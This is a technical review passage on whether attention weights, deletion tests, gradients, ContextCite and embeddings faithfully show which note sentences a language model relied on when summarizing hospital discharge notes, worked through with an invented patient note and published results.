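In these examples, treating later sentences as less reliable would work about as well as using φ, because the scores fall steadily with position in both summaries. φ appears to work in the consultation summary, where the lowest-scoring sentence introduces polycystic ovary syndrome, which nobody in the conversation mentioned. But in the X-ray summary, the last sentence has the lowest score even though it is correct.

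Some decline would occur even if the model spread its attention evenly over the source and the tokens it had already written. Suppose the top source sentence has 20 of the source's 100 tokens. It would get 20% of the attention for the first generated word, but only 10% after the model had written 100 tokens. Yan and colleagues acknowledge this dilution. Comparing φ with sentence position alone would show how much of the AUROC the dilution explains.

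The heading got the highest score in the summary. Claude labelled it unsupported, which is technically right but clinically irrelevant. Yan and colleagues attribute the high score to attention on the prompt's instruction. *Attention Sinks as Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) similarly links attention sinks in the prompt to "attention collapse rather than reliable grounding". High attention to the input can mean that the model is reading the evidence, but it can also fall on tokens that carry no evidence.

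Piya and Beheshti use a broader score in AgenticSum, the system described earlier that filters a hospital note before summarizing it. Their score, AURA, is the share of a generated token's attention that falls anywhere in the source, averaged over the heads and then over the sentence's tokens. They used it on hospital notes from MIMIC-IV, which are closer to the discharge-note setting. But AURA doesn't measure which source sentence gets the attention. If the model attended strongly to "MS" while wrongly writing "multiple sclerosis", AURA would still be high.

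Piya and Beheshti recognize this and pair AURA with a language model that checks each sentence against the note. AgenticSum revises a sentence if its AURA is low or the checker finds it unsupported. In a survey of 23 people, most raters found less invented content in the revised summaries. However, the survey tested the combined system, so we can't tell how much AURA contributed.

Other researchers treat attention as one input to a trained detector. *AggTruth* (2025) aggregates the attention weights that generated tokens place on the source passage into features for the detector. This probably works better than a fixed cut-off on one score, because a detector can learn from labelled errors which patterns matter. *FlashAttention with Statistics* (2026) provides some support, as adding attention features significantly improved F1 in 6 of 12 comparisons and never significantly lowered it.

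### What withholding leaves on the page

ClinTrace can also use its scores to leave the lowest-scoring sentences out of the summary. With HuatuoGPT, leaving out 20% of the sentences raised the share that was fully supported from 61.7% to 72.6%.

| | Fully supported | Not fully supported | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shown | 1,742 | 658 | 2,400 |
| Withheld | 108 | 492 | 600 |
| All | 1,850 | 1,150 | 3,000 |

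The program is fairly selective in what it removes. Of the sentences it removes, 82% are faulty, compared with 38% of all sentences. It catches 492 of the 1,150 faulty sentences, while random removal would have caught only 230. The other 658, or about 57%, remain in the summaries, so more than a quarter of the sentences the clinician reads are not fully supported.

A better score would change this only slightly. Even a perfect one could remove only 600 faulty sentences at this rate, leaving 550 among the 2,400 shown, for a support rate of 77.1%. The main problem is that HuatuoGPT makes too many errors for a 20% cut to fix. Withholding would make more sense with a model that was wrong in one sentence out of 20, but ClinTrace might not rank that model's rarer and subtler errors as well.

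Losing the 108 supported sentences is also a problem. Omissions are already the more common fault in most of the hospital studies described earlier, and a clinician can't check a missing sentence. If the invented summary had included the warfarin plan near the end, where scores tend to be low, the program might have removed it. Marking a low-scoring sentence for review instead of removing it would avoid this loss, provided someone had first checked how often the marks are right.

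### Adding up attention instead of voting

*OmniTrace* (Yan, Guo and colleagues, 2026), which has the same lead author as ClinTrace, uses a simpler method without votes. It adds up all the attention that a generated sentence places on each source unit, which can be a passage of text, an image or a second of audio or video. It averages over all the heads in the last third of the model's layers, while ClinTrace averages over every layer.

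Adding attention weights keeps information that a vote discards. Suppose the word "multiple" places 0.020 of its attention on "PMH: MS, AF" and 0.019 on the echo result. A vote would count only the first sentence. If other words have similar near-ties, the echo result could build up a substantial total without winning a vote.

OmniTrace cites a unit when its score is at least 1.5 times the average score of the other units of the same kind. If the scores are nearly equal, it cites nothing. This improves on Kanwal and Rizzo's above-average rule, because a statement with no particular source should have no highlight.

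This evaluation tested whether the cited units affected the output, which the ClinTrace evaluation did not. Yan, Guo and colleagues replaced the top-ranked units with blank placeholders and measured how much more this lowered the probability of the model's own answer than hiding the same number of random units did. On Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, OmniTrace achieved 77% to 96% of the effect of leave-one-out, a slower method that hides each unit in turn, depending on the type of source. It did so without the 16 to 41 extra runs per question that leave-one-out and a similar method needed. These results are much stronger evidence that attention can be faithful than any agreement with a judge.

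The result did not carry over to every model. For questions about documents that combined text passages with images, OmniTrace reached 95% of leave-one-out's effect on Qwen2.5-Omni but only 23% on MiniCPM-o 4.5. Training a separate weight for each head raised the MiniCPM-o figure to 96%. The information was therefore present in MiniCPM-o's attention, but mostly outside the late layers that the fixed recipe uses.

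Voting was even less reliable. A variant that traced each token to its single most-attended position and filtered the votes did about as well as adding on Qwen2.5-Omni's audio and document questions, but it lost 86% of the effect on MiniCPM's audio questions. ClinTrace's vote isn't identical, but this result is a reason to test it again on any new model.

Adding up attention over a unit's tokens has its own bias, which favors longer units because they have more tokens. In a discharge note, the long warfarin sentence would have an advantage over "PMH: MS, AF", whatever the model was writing. On documents, OmniTrace's score had a correlation of 0.51 with unit length, compared with only 0.09 for leave-one-out. Dividing by length overcorrected, giving a correlation of −0.60. The trained weights reduced the correlation to 0.08, so choosing the right heads seems to be the better remedy.

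Yan, Guo and colleagues also looked at whether total attention to the sources could flag wrong answers. Sentences generated with more attention to the sources did depend on them more, with a rank correlation of 0.60 for documents. But low attention flagged wrong answers only for Qwen2.5-Omni's audio questions, and they conclude that the measure "is not a general detector of wrong answers". This fits the ClinTrace results, since a model can draw heavily on a source and still misread it.

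### Which heads to read

Results are uneven across models because attention heads have different functions, and averaging mixes useful heads with useless ones. For example, in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025) asked the model Phi-3.5-mini about a kicker's shortest field goal in an American football game. One head in layer 19 put high weights on the three distances mentioned in the answer, while heads in layers 6 and 25 put theirs on apparently unrelated text.

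The AT2 method learns how much to rely on each attention head. During training, it removes random parts of the input, measures how the probability of the output changes, and adjusts one coefficient per head to predict those changes. To score a source, it multiplies each head's attention to that source by the head's coefficient and adds the results. Training takes many runs of the model, but the coefficients can then be applied to new texts with little computation. AT2 performed about as well as methods that repeat the removals for every text, even where plain averages of attention were quite inaccurate.

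*MultAttnAttrib* (Tran, Dang and colleagues, 2026) uses only eight attention heads, selected with 90 labelled examples. For each example, the method replaces the true evidence with text of the same length from another document. If a head's attention to that position drops, the head was responding to the content. If it stays the same, the head may attend to that part of the document regardless of its content. This test matters for discharge notes because they often follow a template, and a head that always attends to the medication section would appear to find the evidence for many medication statements.

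Ninety examples are few enough for a hospital to label. However, if no source passes the method's threshold, it falls back on the highest-scoring one. This is a drawback for checking summaries, because every statement gets a source, even when the statement is invented.

Better selection may still miss some heads that matter when a model rewords the note. *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* (2026) points out that some heads transform the content they retrieve instead of copying it, and that methods based on attention weights miss these heads. Expanding "AF" to "atrial fibrillation" is one such transformation, and it depends on a head's values as well as its attention weights.

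Word order also complicates tracing. When a decoder is about to write "multiple", it hasn't yet written "sclerosis", so its attention can't reflect the complete diagnosis. In *Attention with Dependency Parsing Augmentation for Fine-Grained Attribution*, Ding, Luo and colleagues (2024) reduce this problem by analysing the grammar of the finished sentence and combining the sources of related words. They also remove isolated source tokens, which are often attention sinks.

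### Getting at the weights

All of these methods need the attention weights, but many systems don't store them all. These systems use FlashAttention, a faster way to compute attention that works through the weights in small blocks. ClinTrace's published procedure turns FlashAttention off to collect the full set. For a 2,267-token note and a 200-token summary, Qwen3-8B's 36 layers of 32 heads produce about 520 million weights between the summary and the note, or roughly a gigabyte at two bytes each.

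This problem is solvable. OmniTrace keeps only the attention weights for the token the model is currently generating, in the layers it needs. *FlashAttention with Statistics* computes some summary statistics inside the fast attention procedure, though other statistics require a second pass. Training-free methods therefore still need extra computing resources, but that needn't stop a hospital that runs its own model.

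A hospital that rents a closed model such as GPT-4 usually can't read its attention weights, because companies such as OpenAI don't release them. Ding and colleagues instead run an open model over the finished text and read that model's attention. They found that the resulting citations were reliable, and these may well help a clinician check whether the summary is supported. But the highlights come from a model that didn't write the summary, so they are at best indirect evidence of what the original model relied on.

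## Whether attention shows what the model relied on

Even when a highlight comes from the model that wrote the summary, it is faithful only if the highlighted sentence affected what the model wrote. An attention weight describes one step in a long calculation, and several things can prevent a large weight from having a large effect.

### Why a large weight can have little effect

An attention head multiplies each weight by the token's value vector, so a token with a short value vector adds little to the result, however large its weight. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) expresses this as an upper bound on the length of the head's output:

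‖output‖ ≤ Σ αⱼ‖vⱼ‖

αⱼ is the weight on token j and ‖vⱼ‖ is the length of its value vector. Suppose the model is about to write "atrial", and a head puts 0.80 of its weight on the first token of the prompt and 0.15 on "AF". If their value vectors have lengths of 0.1 and 1, the first token contributes 0.08 to the bound and "AF" contributes 0.15. "AF" contributes nearly twice as much even though it has less than a fifth of the first token's weight.

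These numbers are realistic for attention sinks. In LLaMA and other widely used models, the first token often receives the most attention in 98% of heads, although it carries little meaning, according to the survey *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026). *Geometric Analysis of Token Selection in Multi-Head Attention* (2026) found that value vectors at the sink position are 3 to 10 times shorter than typical ones in the same head. The first token's key is also short, but *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024) shows that it still gets a high score because it points in nearly the same direction as the queries. Sinks probably allow a head to contribute almost nothing when no token is useful to it. Its weights must still add up to 1, and putting most of the weight on a token with a short value vector keeps the head's output small.

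A highlighter can ignore the first token, but sinks also appear elsewhere. *On the Existence and Behavior of Secondary Attention Sinks* (2025) found that in DeepSeek-14B, tokens at positions 1,120 and 2,768 behaved normally until layer 22 and then turned into sinks. In a hospital note of 2,267 tokens, a sink at position 1,120 would be about halfway through, and the highlighter might mark the sentence containing it for many unrelated statements. Small base models have weak secondary sinks or none, so a trial on a small model could miss the problem. In older models such as BERT, the classification token is commonly a sink, which is a concern for Kanwal and Rizzo's scorer because it relies on that token's attention.

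A long value vector doesn't guarantee influence either, since later layers can cancel what it adds or not use it. Attention weights in late layers are also hard to tie to particular words, because earlier layers have already mixed information between tokens. Averaging over heads with different functions makes this even harder.

A model's stored knowledge can also override the text it is given. *On Mechanistic Circuits for Extractive Question-Answering* (2025) examined questions that a model answered from memory even though the context contained an answer. Replacing the output of certain feed-forward layers, which process each token separately, with an average led the model to answer 68% of these questions from the context. Attention weights alone wouldn't have shown how strongly the model's memory was interfering with its use of the text.

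Finally, attention contributes to the probabilities of all possible next words, including those the model doesn't choose. Cohen-Wang and colleagues list this among the limits of their own method. If a model gives "multiple" a probability of 0.5 and "mitral" 0.4, it will probably attend to evidence for both. If it then writes "multiple sclerosis", the echo result could be highlighted because it supports "mitral stenosis".

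### The deletion test

A more direct way to find out whether a sentence mattered is to remove it and see what happens. Let Y be a statement in the summary, C the note, and X the instructions together with the summary text before Y. The effect of sentence s is the drop in the logarithm of the statement's probability, a quantity that *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (2026) uses as its leave-one-out score:

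drop(s) = ln p(Y | C, X) − ln p(Y | C without s, X)

For this test, a program feeds the model the words of the existing summary instead of having it write a new one. The program records the probability the model gives those words, first with the full note and then with the shortened one.

Suppose an attention-based highlighter colours sentence 5 of the invented note, the warfarin plan, beside the words "atrial fibrillation". A clinician might well accept this, because warfarin is a common treatment for the condition. The deletion test could give these results:

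| Note given to the model | Probability of "atrial fibrillation" | Drop |
|---|---|---|
| Full note | 0.90 | – |
| Without sentence 5 (warfarin) | 0.88 | 0.02 |
| Without sentence 1 ("PMH: MS, AF") | 0.02 | 3.81 |

Removing the coloured sentence barely changes the probability of the phrase, whereas removing sentence 1 makes the phrase 45 times less likely, so the highlight is plausible but not faithful. The highlight also doesn't show that the phrase is supported, because people take warfarin for other conditions too, such as blood clots in the legs.

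The result depends on which words the program tests. The word "fibrillation" is almost automatic after "atrial", so testing it alone would give a small drop for every sentence in the note. If the program tests a whole summary sentence instead, a large drop could come from any of the sentence's facts.

A drop can also be negative. If deleting the echo result raised the probability of "multiple sclerosis" from 0.50 to 0.70, the drop would be −0.34, meaning that the echo had counted against the diagnosis. Attention weights are never negative, so a heat map can't distinguish evidence for a statement from evidence against it. Some deletion methods lose this information too. *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* describes an extension that sets negative drops to zero and converts the rest into shares of the total. This would hide the fact that the echo counted against the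 diagnosis. Also, if only one sentence had a positive drop, its share would be 100% even if the drop was just 0.02, much as the quantile transform gives every note a darkest sentence.

Deletion is an imperfect reference. Bastings and Filippova (2020), in *The elephant in the interpretability room*, warn that a text with pieces missing may be unlike anything in the training data. The probability may then fall because the input is unusual, not because the model has lost information. Removing a whole sentence from a discharge note is fairly safe in this respect, and safer than removing single words, since real notes vary in what they include.

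### When a note repeats the same fact

The most serious weakness for hospital records is repetition. Suppose a clinician has copied an old line forward, giving the note a seventh sentence: "Known AF, rate controlled."

| Note given to the model | Probability of "atrial fibrillation" | Drop |
|---|---|---|
| Full note | 0.92 | – |
| Without sentence 1 | 0.90 | 0.02 |
| Without sentence 7 | 0.91 | 0.01 |
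| Without both | 0.03 | 3.42 |

When a note states the same thing twice, the model needs only one of the two copies to produce the corresponding phrase in the summary. An auditor who removed one sentence at a time would therefore conclude that the model hardly used either, even though the phrase depends on the note.

Yuan, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *One Fact, Many Places*, measured this effect in long documents such as company reports and research papers. They took questions that a model had answered correctly, hid the location that the benchmark gave as the evidence, and asked again. When the input contained another copy of the fact, 76% to 94% of the answers stayed correct. When they hid every copy they had identified, only 20% to 53% did. Across four models, 41% to 56% of the correct answers survived the first test but failed the second, so hiding a single location would have missed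 their dependence on the fact. For the newest model, GPT-6.1 Sol, 93.8% of answers stayed correct in the first test and 53.1% in the second. Each model had only 25 to 32 correct answers for which the input contained another copy of the fact, and none of the documents were hospital notes, but copying forward probably makes the problem at least as common in hospital records.

Hiding every copy of a fact shows whether the answer depends on it. But if sentences 1 and 7 both mention AF, no combination of deletions can show which one the model used, as Yuan and colleagues point out. This may not matter much to a clinician who wants to check the diagnosis, but it matters more if one of the sentences is out of date.

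Finding the copies is difficult. Searching for the same number or phrase catches most of them but also many false matches; in a discharge note, "5 mg" could belong to several drugs. Yuan and colleagues had a model verify each candidate. Hiding the verified copies closed 78% of the gap between hiding one location and hiding all the annotated ones. Across whole documents, however, the verified search found only about 55% of the pages with copies.

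Methods that delete random subsets of the text handle repetition better, but they give each copy less credit. Suppose a program removes each sentence with a probability of one half, and the model needs only one of n copies. Removing a particular copy then matters only if the other n − 1 are already missing, which happens with probability 1/2ⁿ⁻¹. Each of two copies gets half the credit of a single copy, and each of five gets a sixteenth. When Yuan and colleagues tried a random-deletion method called ContextCite, the benchmark's location received about a third of its usual score if the input contained a copy. An important diagnosis could therefore look unimportant because clinicians recorded it many times.

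Sengupta, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Context Dependence and Reliability in Autoregressive Language Models*, propose scoring each part of the input only by the information it adds to the rest. This stops repetition from inflating a score, but under their mathematics, two exact duplicates each score zero. A highlighter that followed this rule strictly would leave both mentions of AF uncoloured, so it would not help a reader find the source.

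Changing a fact is sometimes more informative than deleting it. In *Cited but Unused*, Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) replaced a value, such as a date, with a false one everywhere in the retrieved passages and asked the model the same question again. A model that reported the false value had used the passages, and one that reported the original value had used its memory. The same test on a discharge note would change the warfarin dose from 5 mg to 4 mg wherever it appears and check which dose the model writes.

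Across six models, 1.2% to 15.7% of the claims that Abbas and colleagues could classify came from memory. The rate depended on how far they moved the date. For Qwen2.5-7B, it rose from 4.6% for a shift of a few years to 16.3% for one of more than a century. In the four models with more than 1.5 billion parameters, 89% to 100% of the claims from memory still had a citation. Leave-one-out deletion separated these claims from the others only weakly, with an AUROC of 0.54 to 0.67.

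These rates probably overstate the problem for patient-specific facts, because the questions tested general knowledge and no model has memorized an invented patient's warfarin dose. They are more relevant to stock phrases such as "Discharged home".

### The debate over attention as explanation

Researchers were debating whether attention explains a model's predictions before large language models were in common use. The main studies date from 2019 and concern small recurrent networks, which read a text word by word and carry a running state forward. A single attention layer then combines the resulting vectors into one prediction. *Attention is not Explanation* (Jain and Wallace, 2019) included two tasks that used discharge notes from MIMIC-III. In one, the network predicted whether a note had the billing code for diabetes, and in the other, whether a patient's anaemia was acute or chronic.

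They first compared attention with two other measures of a word's effect, leave-one-out deletion and the gradient, which is how fast the output changes as the word's input changes slightly. They measured agreement between rankings with Kendall's τ, the share of word pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. A value of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no relation.

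| Attention compared with | No diabetes code | Diabetes code | Acute anaemia | Chronic anaemia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradients, recurrent network | 0.47 | 0.38 | 0.42 | 0.43 |
| Leave-one-out, recurrent network | 0.44 | 0.38 | 0.42 | 0.44 |
| Gradients, no mixing between words | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.81 | 0.81 |

If there are no ties, a τ of 0.42 means that the rankings agree on the order of 71% of word pairs. That is clearly better than chance, but too low to trust a ranking of individual words. Agreement was much higher in a simpler network that processed each word without its neighbours, which suggests that mixing information between words causes much of the disagreement.

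The notes averaged about 2,000 tokens, and the order of hundreds of irrelevant words is mostly noise, which lowers τ. Jain and Wallace acknowledge this but argue that the noise should affect every comparison. On average, agreement between gradients and leave-one-out was more than 0.2 higher than the agreement of either with attention.

They then asked whether different attention weights could give the same prediction. In a simplified example, the prediction depends on a weighted average of one number per word, and three words have the numbers 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1. With weights of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, a heat map would highlight the first word. With weights of 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1, it would highlight the second, but the weighted average is 0.82 in both cases, so the prediction is the same.

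For each note, Jain and Wallace searched for attention weights as far as possible from the originals that changed the output by no more than 0.01. They often found weights close to the maximum possible distance, a Jensen–Shannon divergence of 0.69. Shuffling the weights at random also had little effect in many cases. The main exception was notes the network classified as diabetic, where moving the attention usually changed the prediction. They think a few words almost settle the diagnosis in these notes. A highlight is probably most trustworthy when, as here, the evidence is explicit and in one place.

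Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the correlation results but disputed the argument from alternative weights. Jain and Wallace had chosen new weights separately for each text while leaving the rest of the network unchanged, so perhaps no trained network would produce them. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that a second possible explanation doesn't make the first one false, and they proposed four tests.

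The first test gave every word the same attention weight. F1, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell from 0.775 to 0.706 for diabetes and from 0.938 to 0.899 for anaemia. Attention therefore helped somewhat in the clinical tasks, but it made almost no difference in two news tasks.

Wiegreffe and Pinter trained the same network eight times from different random starting values. For notes without diabetes, the attention weights varied a great deal between runs, so the very different weights that Jain and Wallace found were less remarkable than they seemed. But this is hardly reassuring for someone reading a heat map, because it means the position of the colours can depend partly on chance.

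The third test used the attention weights in a simpler network that processed each word without its context. If the weights identified useful words, they should help this network too.

| Weights given to the simpler network | Diabetes F1 | Anaemia F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Equal for every word | 0.404 | 0.873 |
| Learned by the simpler network | 0.699 | 0.920 |
| From the original recurrent network | 0.753 | 0.931 |
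| From the network trained to attend elsewhere | 0.503 | 0.932 |

The original weights contained useful information about which words mattered. The last row uses weights from the fourth test, in which Wiegreffe and Pinter trained a complete network to copy the original's predictions while attending to different words. These weights were a poor guide on most tasks, and Wiegreffe and Pinter take this as evidence that they are worse explanations than the original weights.

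The clinical results don't fully support that conclusion. For anaemia, the alternative weights worked as well as the originals. For diabetes they did much worse, but they came from an extreme version of the network whose own F1 was 0.690. The table omits a milder version that matched the original's F1 of 0.775 even though its attention differed substantially, with an average divergence of 0.409. Attention can therefore be informative about a note without being the only heat map consistent with the prediction. Wiegreffe and Pinter themselves conclude that attention may serve as a plausible explanation, but that researchers should hesitate to treat it as the "one true, faithful interpretation".

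Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, ran a test closer to sentence highlighting, although their texts were product reviews and online questions. Some of their networks attended to whole sentences, and the texts typically had ten or fewer. They set the largest attention weight to zero, rescaled the others to sum to 1, and checked whether the predicted category changed. They did the same with a randomly chosen weight. In 84% to 90% of texts, neither change altered the prediction.

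Repetition within a text explains some of this, since several sentences can point to the same category. But when Serrano and Smith removed items in ranked order until the prediction changed, ranking by gradient often needed fewer removals than ranking by attention. In every network that mixed information between words, this happened at least 1.6 times as often as the reverse. In networks without mixing, attention did about as well as gradients or better. High attention weights still usually had more effect than randomly chosen ones, so Serrano and Smith call attention a noisy predictor of importance.

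Bastings and Filippova questioned why anyone would use attention to find the inputs that affected a prediction. Saliency methods, such as gradients and deletion, are designed for that purpose and follow the whole calculation from input to output. Computing a gradient takes one extra backward pass through the network and about one line of code, so convenience isn't a strong argument for attention. They added that their argument concerns developers who need a faithful explanation. Attention may still be good enough for a clinician who wants to find a relevant passage quickly.

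The debate lasted partly because nobody has a definitive answer to compare these methods with. Chaszczewicz (2023) notes in *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* that a low correlation between attention and gradients counts against attention only if gradients are close to correct, and that other researchers found little agreement among a range of such methods. Researchers can also train a model to put little attention on words it demonstrably relies on, which further weakens attention as evidence of reliance.

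### Tests on large language models

The older results don't establish whether attention shows what today's summarizers relied on. A recurrent classifier makes one prediction through one attention layer, while a large language model makes a prediction for every token through dozens of layers with many heads each. The additional layers allow more mixing of information between tokens, but researchers also have more attention signals to choose from because there are more heads.

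Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested Llama-3.1-8B and Phi-3.5-mini on four datasets, one of which involved summarizing news articles in up to three sentences. For each generated sentence, they removed the five highest-scoring sources and measured how far its log-probability fell. They also removed random sets of sources and checked whether the scores predicted which removals would lower the log-probability most. Plain averaging across heads did poorly, especially on Phi-3.5-mini, whereas AT2's learned weighting performed well on both models.

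This is good evidence that a large model's attention contains faithful information, and that averaging can lose it. AT2 also worked about as well when Cohen-Wang and colleagues trained it on general instructions instead of examples from the task itself. A hospital might therefore not need a large clinical training set, although someone would have to confirm this on discharge notes. But AT2 adds up the effects of separate sources, so it can't represent cases where two sentences matter only in combination or where either one would be enough.

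*Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) used a cumulative deletion test on Llama 3 8B and Qwen 3 8B. The test removes sentences one at a time, starting with the highest-scoring, and plots the probability of the output after each removal. The faster the probability falls, the more faithful the ranking. A fair comparison must account for how much text each method removes. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) points out that methods differ in how densely they score a text, which can affect the result. For example, a method that highlights half the note will do well if the test deletes everything highlighted.

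OmniTrace's uneven results fit the same pattern. Whether attention is faithful depends on the model and on how a program combines the heads, so a developer has to measure it for each new model.

### Which claims survive

A highlight from an extractive scorer like Kanwal and Rizzo's is faithful in the narrow sense that the program selected the sentence because its attention score was above the average. It doesn't follow that BERT relied on that sentence to predict the diagnosis codes. Jain and Wallace's results on a similar task suggest only moderate agreement between attention and effect on the prediction. Encoding each sentence separately does at least prevent information from leaking between sentences before the program scores them. None of these experiments shows that the highlighted sentences are clinically important, since a model can rely heavily on a sentence that no clinician would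 want in a summary.

For a generated summary, the best-supported claim is that a highlight often leads to a relevant passage. *From Attribution to Abstention* has a similar aim, since it defines attribution in terms of the source sentences that support a statement. The reader still has to judge whether the highlighted sentences support the summary's statement. The stronger claim that a highlighter generally marks sentences its model relied on is reasonable if it is confirmed by deletion tests on that model and on similar notes that remove all copies of a fact together.

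Even then, a good average doesn't establish how the model produced any particular statement. If the summary says "multiple sclerosis" and the highlighter colours "PMH: MS, AF", the model probably read "MS" there, but the colour doesn't show why it chose the wrong expansion. An uncoloured sentence, such as the one that mentions physiotherapy, could have caused the error, and someone would have to delete or change it to find out.

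## Other ways to find the source sentence

In the invented summary, "multiple sclerosis" probably came from sentence 1, "PMH: MS, AF", but no sentence in the note supports it. *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) calls a method contributive if it looks for the sources that caused a statement, and corroborative if it looks for sources that support it. Here, a contributive method should highlight sentence 1, and a corroborative method should highlight nothing.

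Gradients, deletion and learned attention weights are contributive methods because they examine the model that wrote the summary. Embeddings and entailment checks only compare texts, so they are corroborative. Citations that a model writes are corroborative too, although they look like a report of what the model used.

### Gradients

Let F be the log-probability of a summary statement, and let e be the vector for one token in the note. The gradient g measures how fast F changes as each entry of e changes. Multiplying e and g entry by entry gives a vector called Input×Gradient. The sum of its entries estimates how far F would fall if the token's vector shrank to zero. The estimate would be exact if F changed linearly as the vector shrank, but in a language model it doesn't.

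Suppose F is the log-probability of "multiple sclerosis". The token "MS" has e = (2, −1) and g = (0.5, 0.2), so Input×Gradient is (1.0, −0.2). The sum is 0.8, which counts towards the diagnosis. The token "mitral" in the echo result has the same e but g = (−0.5, −0.2), so its sum is −0.8, which counts against the diagnosis. But many highlighters use the length of the Input×Gradient vector instead of the sum, and would give both tokens the same colour because the length is 1.02 for each.

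*An Unsupervised Approach to Achieve Supervised-Level Explainability in Healthcare Records* (Edin, Maistro and colleagues, 2024) introduces AttInGrad, a method that combines attention with gradients to explain medical coding. AttInGrad multiplies each token's attention weight by the length of its Input×Gradient vector. This should reduce the problem of attention sinks, because a token with a large attention weight still gets a low score if its vector is short. Edin and colleagues also trained the coding model to withstand small changes to its input, which made the highlights more plausible. Used together, AttInGrad and this training produced explanations about as good as those of a model trained on human-marked evidence, or better.

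Gradients take more computation for a long summary than for a single prediction, because each summary sentence needs its own backward pass. In timings that Cohen-Wang and colleagues published with AT2, a backward pass through Llama-3.1-8B took up to about four times as long as a forward pass. At that rate, explaining 20 sentences could take as long as 80 forward passes. Despite the extra computation, gradients consistently predicted the effects of deletion less well than AT2 did in their tests.

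### Deleting random sets of sentences

Leave-one-out deletion needs 100 extra runs for a note of 100 sentences. ContextCite can manage with 32, by deleting about half of the sentences each time:

1. The program chooses a random set of sentences to keep and deletes the rest.
2. It records the probability p that the model now gives the existing summary statement, and converts it to a logit, ln(p/(1 − p)). Unlike a probability, a logit has no upper or lower limit.
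3. After repeating this, it fits the equation logit ≈ b + w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + …, where vᵢ is 1 if sentence i was present and 0 if it wasn't.
4. The weight wᵢ becomes the score of sentence i.

In the earlier deletion example for "atrial fibrillation", deleting sentence 1 causes a drop of 6.1 logits, and deleting the warfarin plan causes a drop of 0.2. These drops would roughly equal the two sentences' weights if their effects simply added up.

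Thirty-two runs are normally too few to estimate 100 separate weights. ContextCite uses LASSO, a form of regression that penalizes the total size of the weights and so pushes most of them to zero. This is reasonable because most generated statements depend on only a few sentences. In one published example, 32 runs were enough for a text of 98 sentences.

Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested ContextCite on Llama-3-8B and Phi-3-mini, using two question-answering datasets and one news summary dataset. With 32 runs, it consistently matched or beat averaged attention, gradients, embedding similarity and leave-one-out. Averaged attention came close on Llama but did poorly on Phi. The tests measured how well each method predicted the effects of deleting text, which favours ContextCite because it is fitted to deletions. But those effects are also the best available measure of how much a model relies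 on the text.

ContextCite can take less compute than gradients for a whole summary. The program feeds in the finished text, so a single run gives the probability of every summary sentence, and the same 32 runs can serve all of them. ContextCite needs only the probability of a text that the program supplies, not attention weights or gradients, but not every commercial interface returns that probability.

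The highlighted sentences can also help check whether the source supports the summary. Cohen-Wang and colleagues gave Llama-3-8B only the top-scoring sources for one of its own answers and asked whether the answer followed from them. This identified wrong answers much better than giving the model the whole text. However, this check could fail on the invented summary. The echo result counts against "multiple sclerosis", so its weight would be negative and it wouldn't be among the top sources. A checker that received only "PMH: MS, AF" might well accept the diagnosis. Also including sentences with large negative weights would be safer.

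### Learning which heads to use

AT2's learned coefficients, described earlier, make it unnecessary to repeat the deletions for every note. In symbols, the score of a source s is

score(s) = Σ θₗₕ Aₗₕ(s),

where Aₗₕ(s) is the attention that head h in layer l pays to the source, averaged over the tokens of the generated statement, and θₗₕ is the head's coefficient. Cohen-Wang and colleagues trained the coefficients on 2,000 examples with 32 deletions each, which cost about 64,000 runs of the model. Scoring a new text then took less than half as long as one run, even when the program had to recalculate attention weights that the model hadn't stored.

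ContextCite would use the same 64,000 runs after 2,000 summaries. A hospital that summarizes thousands of notes with one model would therefore save computing time with AT2, but it would have to retrain the coefficients whenever it changed models. For an audit of 50 notes, ContextCite would need much less computing time.

Many newer models write out their reasoning before the final text, which makes it harder to tell what a summary relied on. Cohen-Wang and colleagues also tested AT2 on a small reasoning model, treating sentences in its reasoning as possible sources. Suppose a summarizer wrongly expands "MS" to "multiple sclerosis" in its reasoning and then copies the phrase into the summary. A highlighter that scores only the note would miss the immediate source of the error, which is the reasoning. Deleting sentence 1 might also have little effect unless the program made the model write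 its reasoning again.

### Comparing sentences by meaning

An embedding model turns a sentence into a single vector, and sentences with similar meanings get vectors that point in similar directions. To find a source, the program computes the cosine similarity between the summary sentence's vector u and each note sentence's vector v:

similarity = (u · v) / (‖u‖‖v‖)

It then highlights the note sentence with the highest value. A note of 100 sentences and a summary of 20 require 120 vectors and 2,000 simple comparisons, which is very little work for a modern computer.

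Embedding similarity can't show what the model relied on. If two models wrote the same summary sentence, the highlight would be the same for both, even if only one had used the note. A high similarity score also doesn't prove that the highlighted sentence supports the summary. "CT head: intracranial haemorrhage" would probably score high against "no intracranial haemorrhage", because both contain the words "intracranial haemorrhage".

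ArchEHR-QA, a 2025 competition, shows how difficult the search can be even in short texts. Each system received a patient's question and an excerpt from a discharge note, and had to find the sentences that were essential for an answer. These labels are closer to importance, judged for one particular question, than to support for a statement. Lanz and Pecina (2025), in *CUNI-a at ArchEHR-QA 2025*, compared several small models on the 20 development cases:

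| Method | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Select every sentence | 32.2 | 100.0 | 48.8 |
| Embedding similarity of clinical terms | 37.9 | 76.1 | 50.6 |
| Cross-encoder on clinical terms | 44.3 | 62.3 | 51.8 |
| Combination of four methods | 52.3 | 66.7 | 58.6 |

A cross-encoder processes the question and the sentence together, whereas an embedding model gives each its own vector. The cross-encoder is slower because every pair needs a separate run, and in this test it was barely more accurate than embeddings. Neither method did much better than selecting every sentence. Lanz and Pecina chose the cut-offs on the same 20 cases they tested on, so the scores are somewhat too high.

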